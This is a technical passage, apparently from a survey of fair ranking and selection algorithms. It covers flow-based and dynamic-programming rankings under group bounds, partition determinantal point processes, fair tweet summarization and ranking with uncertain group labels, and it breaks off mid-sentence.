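For any number of disjoint groups, Celis and colleagues guarantee the best ranking under both kinds of bound by turning the task into a *minimum-cost flow* problem. The goal in such a problem is to send a given amount through a network of limited-capacity links at the lowest total cost. Here the amount is $n$ units, one for each position in the ranking.

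Each group has a chain of links numbered from $n$ down to 1. An item placed in position $k$ is represented by a unit of flow that enters its group's chain at link $n$, crosses every link down to link $k$, and leaves for position $k$, which accepts only one unit. Link $k$ therefore carries all the group's units bound for positions 1 through $k$, so the number of units on it is the group's count in the top $k$. Limiting the link to $U_{k\ell}$ units enforces the upper bound. For the lower bound, the first $L_{k\ell}$ units to cross the link each carry a bonus so large that the minimum-cost flow collects all of these bonuses if any flow can.

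The other costs reproduce the utility. Crossing link $k$ costs $W_{i,k+1} - W_{i,k}$ for item $i$, where $W_{i,n+1}$ counts as zero. Along the whole route, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \left(W_{i,j+1} - W_{i,j}\right) = -W_{i,k}.$$

In the equal ranking above, A's candidate with a score of 0.90 is in position 5 of 6. The unit of flow for this candidate crosses link 6 at a cost of −0.3206 and link 5 at a cost of −0.0276. The total, −0.3482, is the negative of the candidate's contribution to the DCG, so the minimum-cost flow gives the ranking with the highest DCG.

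Each link in the network has parallel lanes with the costs of the group's best items, and the units take the cheapest lanes. The network doesn't record which item each unit represents, but under the Monge condition a better item's lane is at least as cheap on every link, so the lanes in use always form complete routes for the group's best items.

The method takes $O(n^2 m \log m)$ time. For 20 places and 2,000 applicants, $n^2m$ is 800,000 before the logarithmic factor, while the greedy algorithm takes 2,040 steps. Celis and colleagues leave open whether a nearly linear algorithm exists for both kinds of bound together.

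The 2018 conference version of Celis and colleagues' paper states this result for any table of values, but the full version requires the Monge condition. Some such restriction is necessary, because *Fairness in Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is *NP-hard* for arbitrary values, even if the groups are disjoint and the bounds apply to a single prefix. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

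### Merging several rankings

Values that violate the Monge condition arise when a system merges several rankings into one, as when a film site combines its users' lists. Chakraborty and colleagues look for the fair ranking closest to all the lists together. They measure distance with the *Spearman footrule*, which adds up how many places each item has moved. Suppose one user ranks film X first and another ranks it ninth, while both rank film Y fifth. X adds eight places to the total distance in any position from 1 to 9, whereas Y adds none in position 5 and eight in position 1 or 9. Neither film is the better one to rank higher, so the swap argument doesn't work.

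Chakraborty and colleagues instead use a *linear program*, a standard method for optimizing a sum under linear constraints. It allows the entries of the assignment matrix to be fractions between 0 and 1, so a solution may satisfy a bound only on average, as in the method of Singh and Joachims. In an example by Celis and colleagues, a ranking of four items may have at most one member of a two-item group in its top two. A linear program could return a solution in which every nonzero entry is a half. This solution is equivalent to a coin toss between a ranking with both members in the top two, which violates the bound, and a ranking with neither.

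For disjoint groups with upper bounds, the monotone and Monge conditions guarantee that some best solution consists of whole numbers. Chakraborty and colleagues obtain the same guarantee for any costs, and for lower and upper bounds together, if the bounds apply only at the last position of the output. The coefficients of the constraints then form a *totally unimodular* matrix, which guarantees that every corner of the set of allowed solutions consists of whole numbers. Some best solution is always at a corner, so their algorithm finds the best fair top $k$ in polynomial time.

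One algorithm for ranking all the items guarantees a total distance of at most twice the optimum, where earlier methods guaranteed three times. It first chooses a fair top $k$ and then arranges the remaining items to add as little distance as possible. In tests, its result was within 2 to 3% of the optimum when it merged seven users' rankings of 268 films in eight genre groups, and within 1% when it merged up to 25 experts' rankings of American football players. However, the group bounds apply only to the top $k$ as a whole, not to shorter prefixes.

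### When groups overlap

When groups overlap, the bounds an item counts toward depend on its *type*, the exact set of groups it belongs to, such as "older woman". If there are few types, Celis and colleagues can still find the best ranking under lower and upper bounds with *dynamic programming*, which builds the solution to a large problem from solutions to smaller ones.

Items of the same type are interchangeable as far as the bounds are concerned, so the algorithm only needs to know how many of each type it has used. Let $D[s_1, \dots, s_q]$ be the highest value of a ranking that contains $s_1$ items of type 1, $s_2$ of type 2, and so on up to type $q$. Together they fill the top $k$, where $k = s_1 + \dots + s_q$. If these numbers break a bound at position $k$, the algorithm sets $D$ to minus infinity. Otherwise it tries each type $t$ for the last position:

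$$D[s_1, \dots, s_q] = \max_t \left( D[s_1, \dots, s_t - 1, \dots, s_q] + W_{i_t k} \right),$$

where $i_t$ is the $s_t$-th best item of type $t$.

The eight candidates have two types, A and B. Under the equal bounds, $D[1,0]$ is 0.95, $D[0,1]$ is 0.82, and $D[2,0]$ is minus infinity because the bounds don't allow two As in the top two. To find $D[1,1]$, the value for one candidate of each type, the algorithm compares adding B second, 0.95 + 0.517 = 1.467, with adding A second, 0.82 + 0.599 = 1.419, and keeps the larger value. It continues until $D[3,3]$, which is the DCG of 2.85 from the table.

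The running time is $O(pqn^q + pm)$, which grows exponentially with the number of types, $q$. For a list of 20, four types give 10,626 combinations to work through and eight types give 3.1 million. Five yes-or-no attributes can produce 32 types, which give 126 trillion combinations.

Celis and colleagues also classify problems by $\Delta$, the largest number of groups that any item belongs to. Disjoint groups have $\Delta = 1$. Bounds on gender and age give $\Delta = 2$, and adding bounds on nationality gives $\Delta = 3$. When $\Delta \geq 3$, even deciding whether any ranking meets the upper bounds is NP-hard.

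For example, suppose every available paper has three authors, and an editor wants a list of $n$ papers in which no author appears twice. Each author is then a group with an upper bound of 1. Deciding whether such a list exists is an NP-hard problem called *hypergraph matching*. If every paper had two authors, fast algorithms for matching in ordinary graphs could decide this, but Celis and colleagues leave the case $\Delta = 2$ open for general bounds.

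This hardness applies to the worst case. Three yes-or-no attributes also give $\Delta = 3$, but dynamic programming can handle them because they produce only eight types. The reading list is difficult because it may have almost as many types as papers.

### Approximation and its price

When there are too many types, Celis and colleagues approximate the best ranking under upper bounds. Their algorithm lists every item-position pair from highest to lowest value. It goes down the list and makes each placement unless the item or position is already taken or the placement would break a bound. This can leave some positions empty, so the algorithm then fills them from the top with unused items, chosen so that the added items would satisfy the bounds on their own.

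The resulting ranking has at least $1/(\Delta+2)$ of the optimal value, or a fifth when $\Delta = 3$. Each placement can rule out at most $\Delta + 2$ placements of the best ranking: one that uses the same item, one that uses the same position, and one for each of the item's groups. None of these is worth more than the placement that ruled it out, because the algorithm makes placements in decreasing order of value. The proof does not need the Monge condition. Celis and colleagues show that guaranteeing a factor of order $\Delta/\log\Delta$ is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

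The guarantee depends on an *abundance condition*. At every position $k$, there must be at least $n$ items whose groups all have upper bounds that rise by at least one between positions $k-1$ and $k$, so that a suitable item is always available to fill a gap. Celis and colleagues expect this to hold almost always in practice, because the web has far more pages than a results page has places, but tight bounds can make it fail even with a large pool. For example, if the top $k$ may contain at most $\lceil k/2 \rceil$ women and at most $\lceil k/2 \rceil$ men, neither bound rises between positions 1 and 2. If every item belongs to one of the two groups, none qualifies at position 2. The condition is easier to meet when the bounds are looser or many items belong to no restricted group.

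Even when the condition holds, the ranking can contain up to twice as many items from a group as the bound allows, because the original placements and the added items can each use up the full bound. A group limited to half of the top ten could then fill all of it, and the Binary Unfair Rate would count that list as unfair to everyone left out. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that a twofold violation effectively removes bounds of about $k/2$ or more. They expect large violations to be rare because they require high-scoring items that belong to many groups, but their purely theoretical paper does not test this. For strict quotas on a few attributes, dynamic programming is safer.

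### Changing the scoring formula

The algorithms described so far keep the scores and change the order. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) presents an algorithm that looks for a different scoring formula whose top $k$ already satisfies the bounds. In Cai's example, a college gives equal weight to school grades and a test score, and the top 500 applicants include 150 women and 30 Black applicants. The bounds require at least 200 women and 50 Black applicants. The admissions officer allows each weight to vary between 0.45 and 0.55, and the algorithm either finds weights in that range that meet both bounds, such as 0.54 for grades and 0.46 for the test, or reports that there are none.

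This approach is attractive because it applies one formula to everyone. Cai argues that imposing group bounds after scoring can amount to using different criteria for different groups, which may carry legal risks, and cites the US case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The formula is still chosen for its effect on groups, so a critic could object that this approach only moves the different treatment to an earlier step.

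Ties make the problem hard. If ten applicants tie for the last four places, whether the list meets the bounds can depend on which four are chosen. Cai counts a formula as fair if at least one way of breaking the ties meets the bounds. With many overlapping groups, even checking a given formula is NP-hard. If all applicants tie and every group needs at least one member on the list, the check amounts to *set cover*, the problem of covering a collection of elements with as few sets as possible.

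The solution uses types much as the dynamic program does. Tied applicants in the same protected groups are interchangeable, so the algorithm only has to decide how many of each type to take. With a fixed number of protected groups and a small $k$, the check then takes time proportional to the size of the data. The search for a fair formula is slower, and its running time depends heavily on how many attributes go into the score. Cai's algorithm was much faster than the earlier method on two exam scores for 384,977 applicants to Indian engineering colleges. But with six attributes of 7,214 criminal defendants, it did not finish a list of 100 within 20 hours, and a standard optimization solver did better.

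Cai also shows that making the smallest change of weights that gives a fair selection is fragile. The new weights lie exactly on the edge of the range of fair formulas, so a slight move back towards the original weights makes the selection unfair again. Cai instead minimizes the loss in the selected applicants' total score, measured by the original formula. Many different weights can produce the same best list, so the algorithm can choose weights well inside the fair range.

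## Choosing a varied set with fixed group quotas

Image results and tweet summaries are often sets, in which order hardly matters. If a set's utility is the sum of its items' scores and the groups are disjoint, quotas are easy to meet by taking the highest-scoring items from each group until its quota is full. However, the highest-scoring items may all be alike. Rewarding variety makes the choice harder because an item's value then depends on what else is in the set.

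### Variety as volume

We can measure variety by describing each item with a *feature vector*, a list of numbers. Suppose a system has four pictures for the query "doctor" and records how much medical equipment and how much office furniture each one shows. The pictures of women are W1 = (2, 0) and W2 = (0, 1), and the pictures of men are M1 = (3, 1) and M2 = (1, 2).

Two vectors $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$ span a parallelogram with squared area

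$$|u|^2|v|^2 - (u \cdot v)^2 = |u|^2|v|^2 \sin^2\theta.$$

The area is zero if the vectors point in the same direction, and for given lengths it is largest if they are at right angles. W1 and M1, which both show mainly medical equipment, are 18 degrees apart and have a squared area of 4. W1 and M2 are 63 degrees apart and have a squared area of 16. The area also depends on the vectors' lengths. W2 and M1 are 72 degrees apart, but their squared area is only 9 because W2 is short.

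For a larger set $S$, the area becomes a volume. If $V_S$ is the matrix whose rows are the set's feature vectors, the squared volume is the determinant

$$G(S) = \det(V_S V_S^{\top}).$$

A *determinantal point process* (DPP) draws a random set $S$ with probability proportional to $G(S)$. *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) describes DPPs as models of repulsion that come from quantum physics and random matrix theory. The version used for summaries, called a *k-DPP*, fixes the set's size at $k$. It is closely related to volume-squared sampling in numerical linear algebra, according to *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026).

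A DPP can diversify a set only on the traits its features describe. It also needs at least as many features as the set has items, because with fewer features the item vectors span no volume, as with three vectors in a plane.

### Adding quotas

The features of the four pictures don't include gender, and a 2-DPP most often picks the two men, whose squared area is 25. In their paper on data summarization, Celis and colleagues restrict the draw to sets with exactly $k_i$ items from each group $i$. Among those sets, the probability is still proportional to $G(S)$. Their 2016 workshop paper, *How to be Fair and Diverse?*, first defined this distribution, which they call a *partition DPP*, or P-DPP. With quotas of one woman and one man, the probabilities change as follows.

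| Pair | Squared area | No quotas | One woman, one man |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1, M1 | 4 | 7% | 13% |
| W1, M2 | 16 | 27% | 53% |
| W2, M1 | 9 | 15% | 30% |
| W2, M2 | 1 | 2% | 3% |
| W1, W2 | 4 | 7% | 0 |
| M1, M2 | 25 | 42% | 0 |

The squared areas add up to 59, and the mixed pairs account for 30 of that. The partition DPP sets the probabilities of the other two pairs to zero and multiplies those of the mixed pairs by 59/30, so the pair W1 and M2 is still 16 times as likely as the pair W2 and M2.

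Many other distributions would also meet the quotas, but this one is the closest to the original k-DPP. Celis and colleagues measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which for distributions $r$ and $q$ is

$$D(r \,\|\, q) = \sum_S r(S) \log \frac{r(S)}{q(S)}.$$

Let $q$ be the k-DPP, $q^*$ the partition DPP, and $r$ any distribution that always meets the quotas. Since $q^*$ is $q$ divided by the probability that $q$ meets the quotas,

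$$D(r \,\|\, q) = D(r \,\|\, q^*) + \log\frac{1}{\Pr_q(\text{quotas met})}.$$

The last term is the same for every $r$, and $D(r \,\|\, q^*)$ is zero only if $r$ equals $q^*$. The partition DPP therefore meets the quotas while changing the original distribution as little as possible.

### Why drawing from it is hard

Without quotas, exact sampling is fast. *Determinantal sampling on general spaces* (2026) gives the running time of a basic method as $O(Nn^2)$ per sample for $N$ items and $n$ features. With quotas, redrawing from a k-DPP until a set meets them can take very many draws, because the chance that a set does so can be arbitrarily small (Celis, Deshpande and colleagues, 2016, *On the Complexity of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes*).

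Running a separate DPP for each group is fast and meets the quotas, but it can pick two nearly identical pictures. In the example, W1 is the longer of the women's vectors and M1 is the longer of the men's. Separate draws choose this nearly parallel pair 53% of the time, compared with 13% under the partition DPP.

Exact sampling is possible if there are few groups. The method gives every woman's picture a weight $x$ and every man's a weight $y$, and puts these weights on the diagonal of a matrix $X$. Then $\det(I + V^{\top} X V)$, where $V$ contains all the feature vectors, is a polynomial in which the coefficient of $x^a y^b$ is the total squared volume of all sets with $a$ women and $b$ men. For the four pictures it is

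$$(1 + 4x + 10y)(1 + x + 5y) - 25y^2,$$

and the coefficient of $xy$ is 30, the total for the mixed pairs. A computer can find the coefficients by evaluating the determinant for many values of $x$ and $y$. Once it can compute such totals, it can draw the set item by item with the correct probabilities.

Each additional group adds a variable, so the running time for $m$ items and $p$ groups is $m^{O(p)}$. With an unlimited number of groups, the problem is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Even a fast approximation that works for all data may not exist.

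### Sample-and-Project

Celis and colleagues' faster algorithm, Sample-and-Project, draws one item at a time and discounts whatever the remaining items have in common with it.

1. Pick any group whose quota is not yet full.
2. Draw one of its items with probability proportional to the squared length of the item's current vector.
3. From every other vector, subtract the part that is parallel to the one just drawn.
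4. Repeat until all quotas are full.

Suppose the algorithm starts with the women. The squared lengths of W1 and W2 are 4 and 1, so it draws W1 with probability 80%. W1 points along the first axis, and removing that direction turns M1 from (3, 1) into (0, 1) and M2 from (1, 2) into (0, 2). The squared lengths are now 1 and 4, so it draws M2 with probability 80%, although M1 was originally longer. If it had drawn W2 first, the men's vectors would have become (3, 0) and (1, 0), and it would have drawn M1 with probability 90%.

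| Pair | Exact partition DPP | Women first | Men first | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1, M1 | 13% | 16% | 21% | 53% |
| W1, M2 | 53% | 64% | 31% | 27% |
| W2, M1 | 30% | 18% | 46% | 13% |
| W2, M2 | 3% | 2% | 2% | 7% |

The method works because a parallelogram's area is its base times its height, and the projection in step 3 leaves only the height. Multiplying together each chosen vector's squared length at the time it is drawn therefore gives $G(S)$. The probabilities are not exact because each draw is made without accounting for the lengths that will remain for later draws. The men's squared lengths add up to 10 after W2 is drawn, but only 5 after W1 is drawn. An exact sampler would account for this difference and draw W2 a third of the time instead of a fifth.

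After each of the $k$ draws, the algorithm updates $n$ numbers for each of the $m$ items, so it takes $O(mnk)$ time. Choosing 400 of 5,000 records, each with 992 features, takes about two billion elementary steps.

### Exact quotas, approximate probabilities

Every set that Sample-and-Project returns meets the quotas exactly. Celis and colleagues' guarantee for the probabilities is much weaker and depends on how varied each group is. It uses the *singular values* of the feature vectors, which measure how far a collection extends in each of its main directions, from largest to smallest. The groups are *β-balanced* if each group's $j$-th singular value is at least $1/\beta$ times the whole pool's, for every $j$. In that case, the probability that the algorithm returns a set $S$ is at most

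$$k_1! \cdot k_2! \cdots k_p! \cdot \beta^{2k} \cdot q^*(S).$$

The factorials appear because the algorithm can draw the same set in many orders, and the proof adds up a bound for each order. The power of $\beta$ accounts for the mismatch between the groups and the pool.

For the four pictures, $\beta$ is 2.03 and the factor is about 17. But no pair's probability in the table is more than 1.54 times too high, so the bound is loose even here.

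For a page of 40 pictures with two quotas of 20, the factorials give $(20!)^2 \approx 6 \times 10^{36}$. With two groups, $\beta$ is at least $\sqrt{2}$, because the squared singular values of the groups have to add up to those of the pool. This multiplies the factor by at least $2^{40}$, bringing it to at least $6 \times 10^{48}$. The theorem would therefore still hold if the algorithm drew only from sets whose combined probability under the exact distribution was about $10^{-49}$. It does rule out sets with zero volume, such as those containing the same picture twice, but any confidence that the usual output is varied has to come from experiments.

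Without β-balance, the algorithm can fail outright. In an example adapted from Celis and colleagues, the women's pictures show 20 unrelated scenes, the men's pictures show only ten of those scenes, and each group has a quota of ten. A set without repetition must show men in all ten of their scenes and women in the other ten. If the algorithm draws the women's pictures first, it has one chance in 184,756 of leaving the men's ten scenes unused. Starting with the men's pictures would avoid the problem, but step 1 allows either order.

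Celis and colleagues prove that if the pool is divided into groups at random and no single item is too unusual, $\beta$ is close to $\sqrt{p}$ with probability at least 37%. But real groups are not formed at random. For example, if one group's photographs come mostly from a single news agency, they may vary much less than the pool does.

### Photographs and census records

To test the method, Celis and colleagues collected pictures from Google using the searches "Scientist Male", "Scientist Female", "Painter Male" and "Painter Female". They described each picture by how often each of 128 kinds of small visual detail appeared in it. They then made pools with between 10% and 50% men by keeping all the pictures of women and a random selection of the pictures of men. From each pool they drew sets of 40 pictures, roughly a first page of results, and repeated this 200 times. The quotas were 20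 men and 20 women throughout. With 10% men in the pool, a random set would have contained four men on average.

The measure of unfairness was the KL divergence between an equal split across the four search terms and the set's actual split. Only gender had quotas, so the split between scientists and painters could still be uneven. Even so, the sets with quotas were significantly fairer than random sets and k-DPP sets, both of which became more unbalanced as the pool did.

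The sets with quotas were also significantly more varied than random sets and sets from separate DPPs for each gender. The k-DPP's average diversity was higher than that of the sets with quotas, but the difference was not significant. Celis and colleagues used Sample-and-Project for every kind of DPP, so these results are evidence for the approximate algorithm itself, but they do not show how close it comes to the exact distribution.

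The second experiment used 5,000 records of adults from US census data, 32% of them women and 14% non-Caucasian. The researchers drew 100 sets of 400 records with each method and measured the logarithm of each set's squared volume.

| Method | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Random set | −67 | −67 |
| k-DPP, no quotas | 489 | 487 |
| Partition DPP, equal quotas | 490 | 476 |
| Partition DPP, proportional quotas | 482 | 488 |
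| Separate DPPs, equal quotas | 410 | 366 |
| Separate DPPs, proportional quotas | 409 | 426 |

The standard deviations for the DPP methods are between 11 and 17, so the quotas reduce diversity only a little, while choosing for each group separately reduces it a lot. The paper's table shows no loss with equal quotas for gender or proportional quotas for race, but its text mistakenly swaps the two quota types.

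Selecting for variety slightly raised the shares of the smaller groups even without quotas. The unfairness scores of the k-DPP sets correspond to about 39% women and 18% non-Caucasians, above their shares of the pool but well below half.

Quotas can also be ranges. On the same census data, *Fairness in Streaming Submodular Maximization* (2020) lets each racial group have between 0.9 and 1.1 times its proportional number, with the lower limit rounded down and the upper limit rounded up. A group that makes up a tenth of the pool gets between 9 and 11 places out of 100.

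### The price of fairness

Celis and colleagues define the *price of fairness* as $D(q^* \,\|\, q)$, the KL divergence between the partition DPP $q^*$ and the k-DPP $q$. By the formula above, this equals $\log(1/\Pr_q(\text{quotas met}))$, so it would be zero if the k-DPP always met the quotas. For the four pictures, the k-DPP meets the quotas with probability 30/59, which gives $\ln(59/30) = 0.68$.

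Their theorem gives conditions under which the price is close to zero. The main condition is that each group $i$'s singular values drop sharply after the $k_i$-th. The group's items then vary in effectively only $k_i$ ways, so an item beyond the $k_i$-th would add almost no volume. The k-DPP therefore rarely takes more than $k_i$ items from any group, and since the quotas add up to $k$, it rarely takes fewer. Under these conditions, the k-DPP meets all the quotas with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and the price is at most $\log(1/(1-\varepsilon))$.

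An experiment with 200 random vectors shows the effect. A third of them were in one group, and both groups had a quota of 50. At first, the k-DPP took about a third of each set from the smaller group. After the researchers divided each group's singular values beyond the 50th by 150, almost every set was split evenly, even though the k-DPP didn't enforce the quotas.

However, the conditions are very strict. For 128 features, two quotas of 20 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each group's 21st singular value would have to be less than 1/52,000 of its 20th. Celis and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation for the small loss of diversity in their experiments, but they do not show that the photographs or the census records meet its conditions.

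The definition also measures how rarely a k-DPP would meet the quota by chance, rather than how much diversity the quota removes. When about 18% of a typical k-DPP set is non-Caucasian, a set of 400 almost never has exactly 200 non-Caucasians, so the price of an equal quota is very high. Yet the average log volume fell only from 487 to 476. A user who wants to know how much variety the quotas remove needs the comparison of log volumes.

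In *Core-sets for Fair and Diverse Data Summarization*, Mahabadi and Trajanovski (2023) measured the percentage of diversity lost when they selected Reddit messages under quotas for four time periods. The loss depended heavily on the diversity measure. It was at most 1.2% for the sum of the distances between all pairs of messages, but between 44% and 52% for the smallest distance between any two, which a single pair of similar messages is enough to make small.

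### Summarizing tweets

Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, applied group quotas to extractive summaries of tweets. They used three collections:

- 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, 62% of them by women
- 488 tweets about the #MeToo movement, 56% by women
- 2,120 tweets about the 2016 US election, of which 62% were pro-Republican, 31% pro-Democratic and 7% neutral

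Within each collection, the groups' tweets were of similar textual quality but differed in content. For example, women reported serious side effects of Claritin, such as heart palpitations, that men did not mention. A summary that leaves out a group can therefore omit information that only that group reported.

Dash and colleagues consider equal representation, proportional representation and a looser rule called *no adverse impact*, which they take from US employment practice. Under this rule, no group's selection rate, the fraction of its tweets that enter the summary, may be below 80% of the highest group's rate. The method of Celis and colleagues uses exact quotas and no such percentage, although some work on generated text cites them for its choice of threshold.

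The researchers used eight existing summarizers to select 50 tweets from each collection. Of the 24 summaries, 18 violated the 80% rule. The direction of the imbalance depended on the summarizer. For #MeToo, proportional representation would require 28 tweets by women, but one summarizer selected 34 and another selected 20.

Their own summarizer, FairSumm, looks for the set $S$ with the highest value of

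$$F(S) = \lambda_1 \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j} \mathrm{sim}(i,j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{c} \sqrt{\sum_{j \in S \cap C_c} r_j}.$$

The first part is *coverage*, the total similarity between the chosen tweets and the whole collection. The second part rewards variety. The clusters $C_1, C_2, \dots$ contain similar tweets, and $r_j$ is tweet $j$'s average similarity to the collection. If every $r_j$ is 1, two tweets from different clusters add 2, while two from the same cluster add only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. A tweet's coverage doesn't depend on what else is in the summary, so only the square root discourages repetition.

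FairSumm caps the number of tweets from each group. The caps add up to 50, so a full summary contains exactly the intended number from each. FairSumm begins with a high threshold and adds any tweet that would raise $F$ by at least that much, unless the tweet's group has reached its cap. It then lowers the threshold step by step, going through the tweets again each time. This works well because $F$ has diminishing returns, meaning that a tweet never adds more to a summary than it would to part of that summary. The method has a proven approximation guarantee, though it may miss the best summary.

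To judge quality, three people each picked a summary from every collection. The table shows the ROUGE-1 F1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with theirs. The last column gives the scores when FairSumm summarized each group separately and combined the results.

| Collection | No quotas | Equal | Proportional | Proportional, groups separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | 0.545 | 0.552 | 0.568 | 0.541 |
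| #MeToo | 0.569 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.622 |
| US election | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.490 | 0.454 |

When FairSumm chose from all the groups together, quotas always raised the ROUGE score. A constraint can never raise the maximum of $F$, but it can raise ROUGE, which measures something else. Dash and colleagues suggest that the people who wrote the reference summaries intuitively kept the groups' proportions, though nobody had mentioned fairness to them. If so, the comparison favors proportional quotas. The smallest gains, such as 0.007, are also weak evidence, because each comes from only one collection.

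Separate summaries scored lower than joint ones with the same quotas, probably because, as with separate DPPs, if men and women make the same point, both summaries may include it.

Dash and colleagues also tried using FA\*IR to re-rank the output of existing summarizers, an approach that suits a company that wants to keep its own system. Re-ranking mostly changed scores only slightly, and on #MeToo a re-ranked neural summarizer matched more of the reference summaries' word pairs than FairSumm did. But FA\*IR handles only two groups, so they could not use it for the election tweets, which have more.

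Meeting a quota of tweets does not guarantee that a summary represents opinions. Dash and colleagues describe two groups of equal size, one whose members all agree and one whose members hold many different views. With equal quotas, half of the summary repeats a single opinion, while the other half omits some of the second group's views. Dash and colleagues leave open whether a summary should represent demographic groups or opinions.

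### Core-sets for large collections

A *core-set* is a small subset of a collection that contains a solution nearly as good as the best one in the whole collection. Mahabadi and Trajanovski build a core-set for each group, then choose the final set from the combined core-sets so that it meets each group's quota exactly. Because they choose from all the groups at once, they can still avoid picking similar items from different groups.

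For the sum of pairwise distances, the construction starts with any item in the group and repeatedly adds the item farthest from those already chosen, until it has $k_i$ centers. It then adds up to $k_i$ of the items nearest to each center, because the best set may contain several items from the same neighborhood and each needs a substitute. The core-set has on the order of $k_i^2$ items regardless of the group's size, so a quota of 20 requires a few hundred items.

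The proof guarantees at least 1/80 of the best possible diversity when every quota is at least two. On the Reddit messages, core-sets made selection 130 to 850 times faster and reduced diversity by at most 1.5%. When new messages arrive, the system can keep the core-sets of earlier periods and process only the new batch. These results are for diversity measured by distances and do not carry over directly to diversity measured by volume, as in a DPP.

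## When group labels are uncertain or missing

The bounds and quotas described so far assume that every item's group is known, but often it isn't. Pictures on the web are rarely labeled with the gender of the people in them, job applicants may not want to state their race, and in some places the law stops employers from asking. Some organizations therefore guess people's groups from other information. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) reports that lenders and health insurers in the United States estimate people's race from their surnames and addresses.

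### How guessed labels defeat a constraint

Suppose a list of 20 must contain equal numbers of women and men. The pool has ten people who are certainly men, ten whom a classifier rates as 51% likely to be women, and ten who are certainly women but score slightly lower than the rest. If the system gives everyone their most likely label, it counts the uncertain ten as women. The highest-scoring list that appears to meet the requirement then consists of them and the ten men. But on average only 5.1 of the uncertain ten are women, so the list has about 15 men and 5 women. This example is adapted from a proof in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022).

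Drawing each label at random according to its probability doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the 1,000 people with the highest scores each have a 5% chance of being a woman. About 50 of them get the label "woman", and the algorithm fills its ten places for women from those 50. The draw adds no information about who is a woman, so each of the ten still has a 5% chance of being one. The list of 20 contains one woman on average.

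Ghosh and colleagues tested how DetConstSort, one of the LinkedIn algorithms, performs with inferred labels. They re-ranked lists of chess players, startup founders and equestrians, using race and gender labels that software had inferred from names or faces. They then measured fairness using self-reported gender, and race as perceived by paid online workers. With one set of inferred labels, the re-ranked chess list was less fair than the original. The software had labeled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white, so Hispanic men had a smaller share of the top places after the re-ranking than before it.

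For the equestrians, re-ranking with inferred labels came much closer to the result with correct labels, so the damage from inferred labels depends on which people the software mislabels. The chess list had about the same utility whether or not re-ranking made it fairer, so an operator who monitors only utility would not notice when re-ranking failed to improve fairness. Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to use inferred labels unless the labels are extremely accurate.

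### Probabilities instead of labels

Mehrotra and Vishnoi's model uses group-membership probabilities directly. Item $i$ belongs to group $\ell$ with a known probability $q_{i\ell}$, independently of all other items. The groups can be disjoint or overlap.

The model is an exact fit for surveys that protect privacy through *randomized response*, which flips each person's answer with a publicly known probability. If 30 of 100 people are women and the survey flips a fifth of the answers, about 24 women and 14 men will be recorded as women. Someone recorded as a woman therefore has a 24/38 = 63% chance of being one. In other settings, the probabilities can come from a classifier's confidence scores or from census data on surnames.

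When the true groups are unknown, a ranking can satisfy a bound only with some probability. The simplest requirement is that, with high probability, no group exceeds its bound by more than a fixed percentage at any position. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that sometimes no ranking can meet this requirement. Suppose each person is independently equally likely to belong to either of two groups. Equal representation allows each group one of the top two places. Any two people ranked there have a 50% chance of belonging to the same group, which would then have twice its allowance. Any fixed percentage below 100% would therefore be exceeded at least half the time.

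The uncertainties about individuals average out further down the list. The chance that one of the groups exceeds half the places by more than 20% is 50% for the top two, 34% for the top ten and 3.5% for the top 100. A group's count in the top $k$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}/2$, which is $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its fair share of $k/2$. That fraction is 32% at position 10 and 10% at position 100.

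Mehrotra and Vishnoi therefore let the permitted excess $\varepsilon_k$ vary with the position. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the ranking must satisfy

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i \in G_\ell} x_{ij} \;\le\; U_{k\ell}\,(1+\varepsilon_k) \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } \ell,$$

where $G_\ell$ is the unknown true group and $x$ is the assignment matrix.

### Constraining the expected count

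Finding the best ranking under this condition is NP-hard even with two groups. Mehrotra and Vishnoi replace it with a limit on each group's expected count, which is the sum of its members' probabilities:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_{i\ell}\,x_{ij} \;\le\; U_{k\ell}\left(1+\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt{c}}\Big)\gamma_k\right), \qquad \gamma_k = 12\,\log\frac{2np}{\delta}\;\max_\ell \sqrt{\frac{1}{U_{k\ell}}}.$$

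Here $n$ is the number of positions, $p$ is the number of groups, and $c$ is a constant greater than 1 that the user chooses.

In the example with 20 places, the list of ten men and ten uncertain people has an expected count of 14.9 men, far above the limit of ten. A list with five of the men, the ten uncertain people and five of the women has expected counts of 9.9 men and 10.1 women. The limits need only a little slack to allow this list, and it loses little utility because the women's scores are only slightly lower than those of the men they replace.

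Without any slack, the constraint could exclude excellent rankings for exceeding the limit slightly. Suppose only one candidate has any value to the user, and she is certainly a woman, while everyone else has a 50% chance of being a woman. Any list of ten that includes her has an expected count of 5.5 women. If the limit is five, a strict constraint would exclude her, leaving a list with no value to the user.

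With probability at least $1-\delta$, the best ranking under the relaxed constraint stays within $1 + c\gamma_k$ times the true bounds. Its utility is at least that of any ranking that meets, with the same probability, the stricter limit of $1+(c-\sqrt{c})\gamma_k$. For equal representation, $\gamma_k$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$ up to logarithmic factors, so the permitted excess follows the same pattern as the coin tosses.

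No method can improve much on this pattern. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that for some probabilities, no ranking can achieve an excess $\varepsilon_k$ (of at most 1) below

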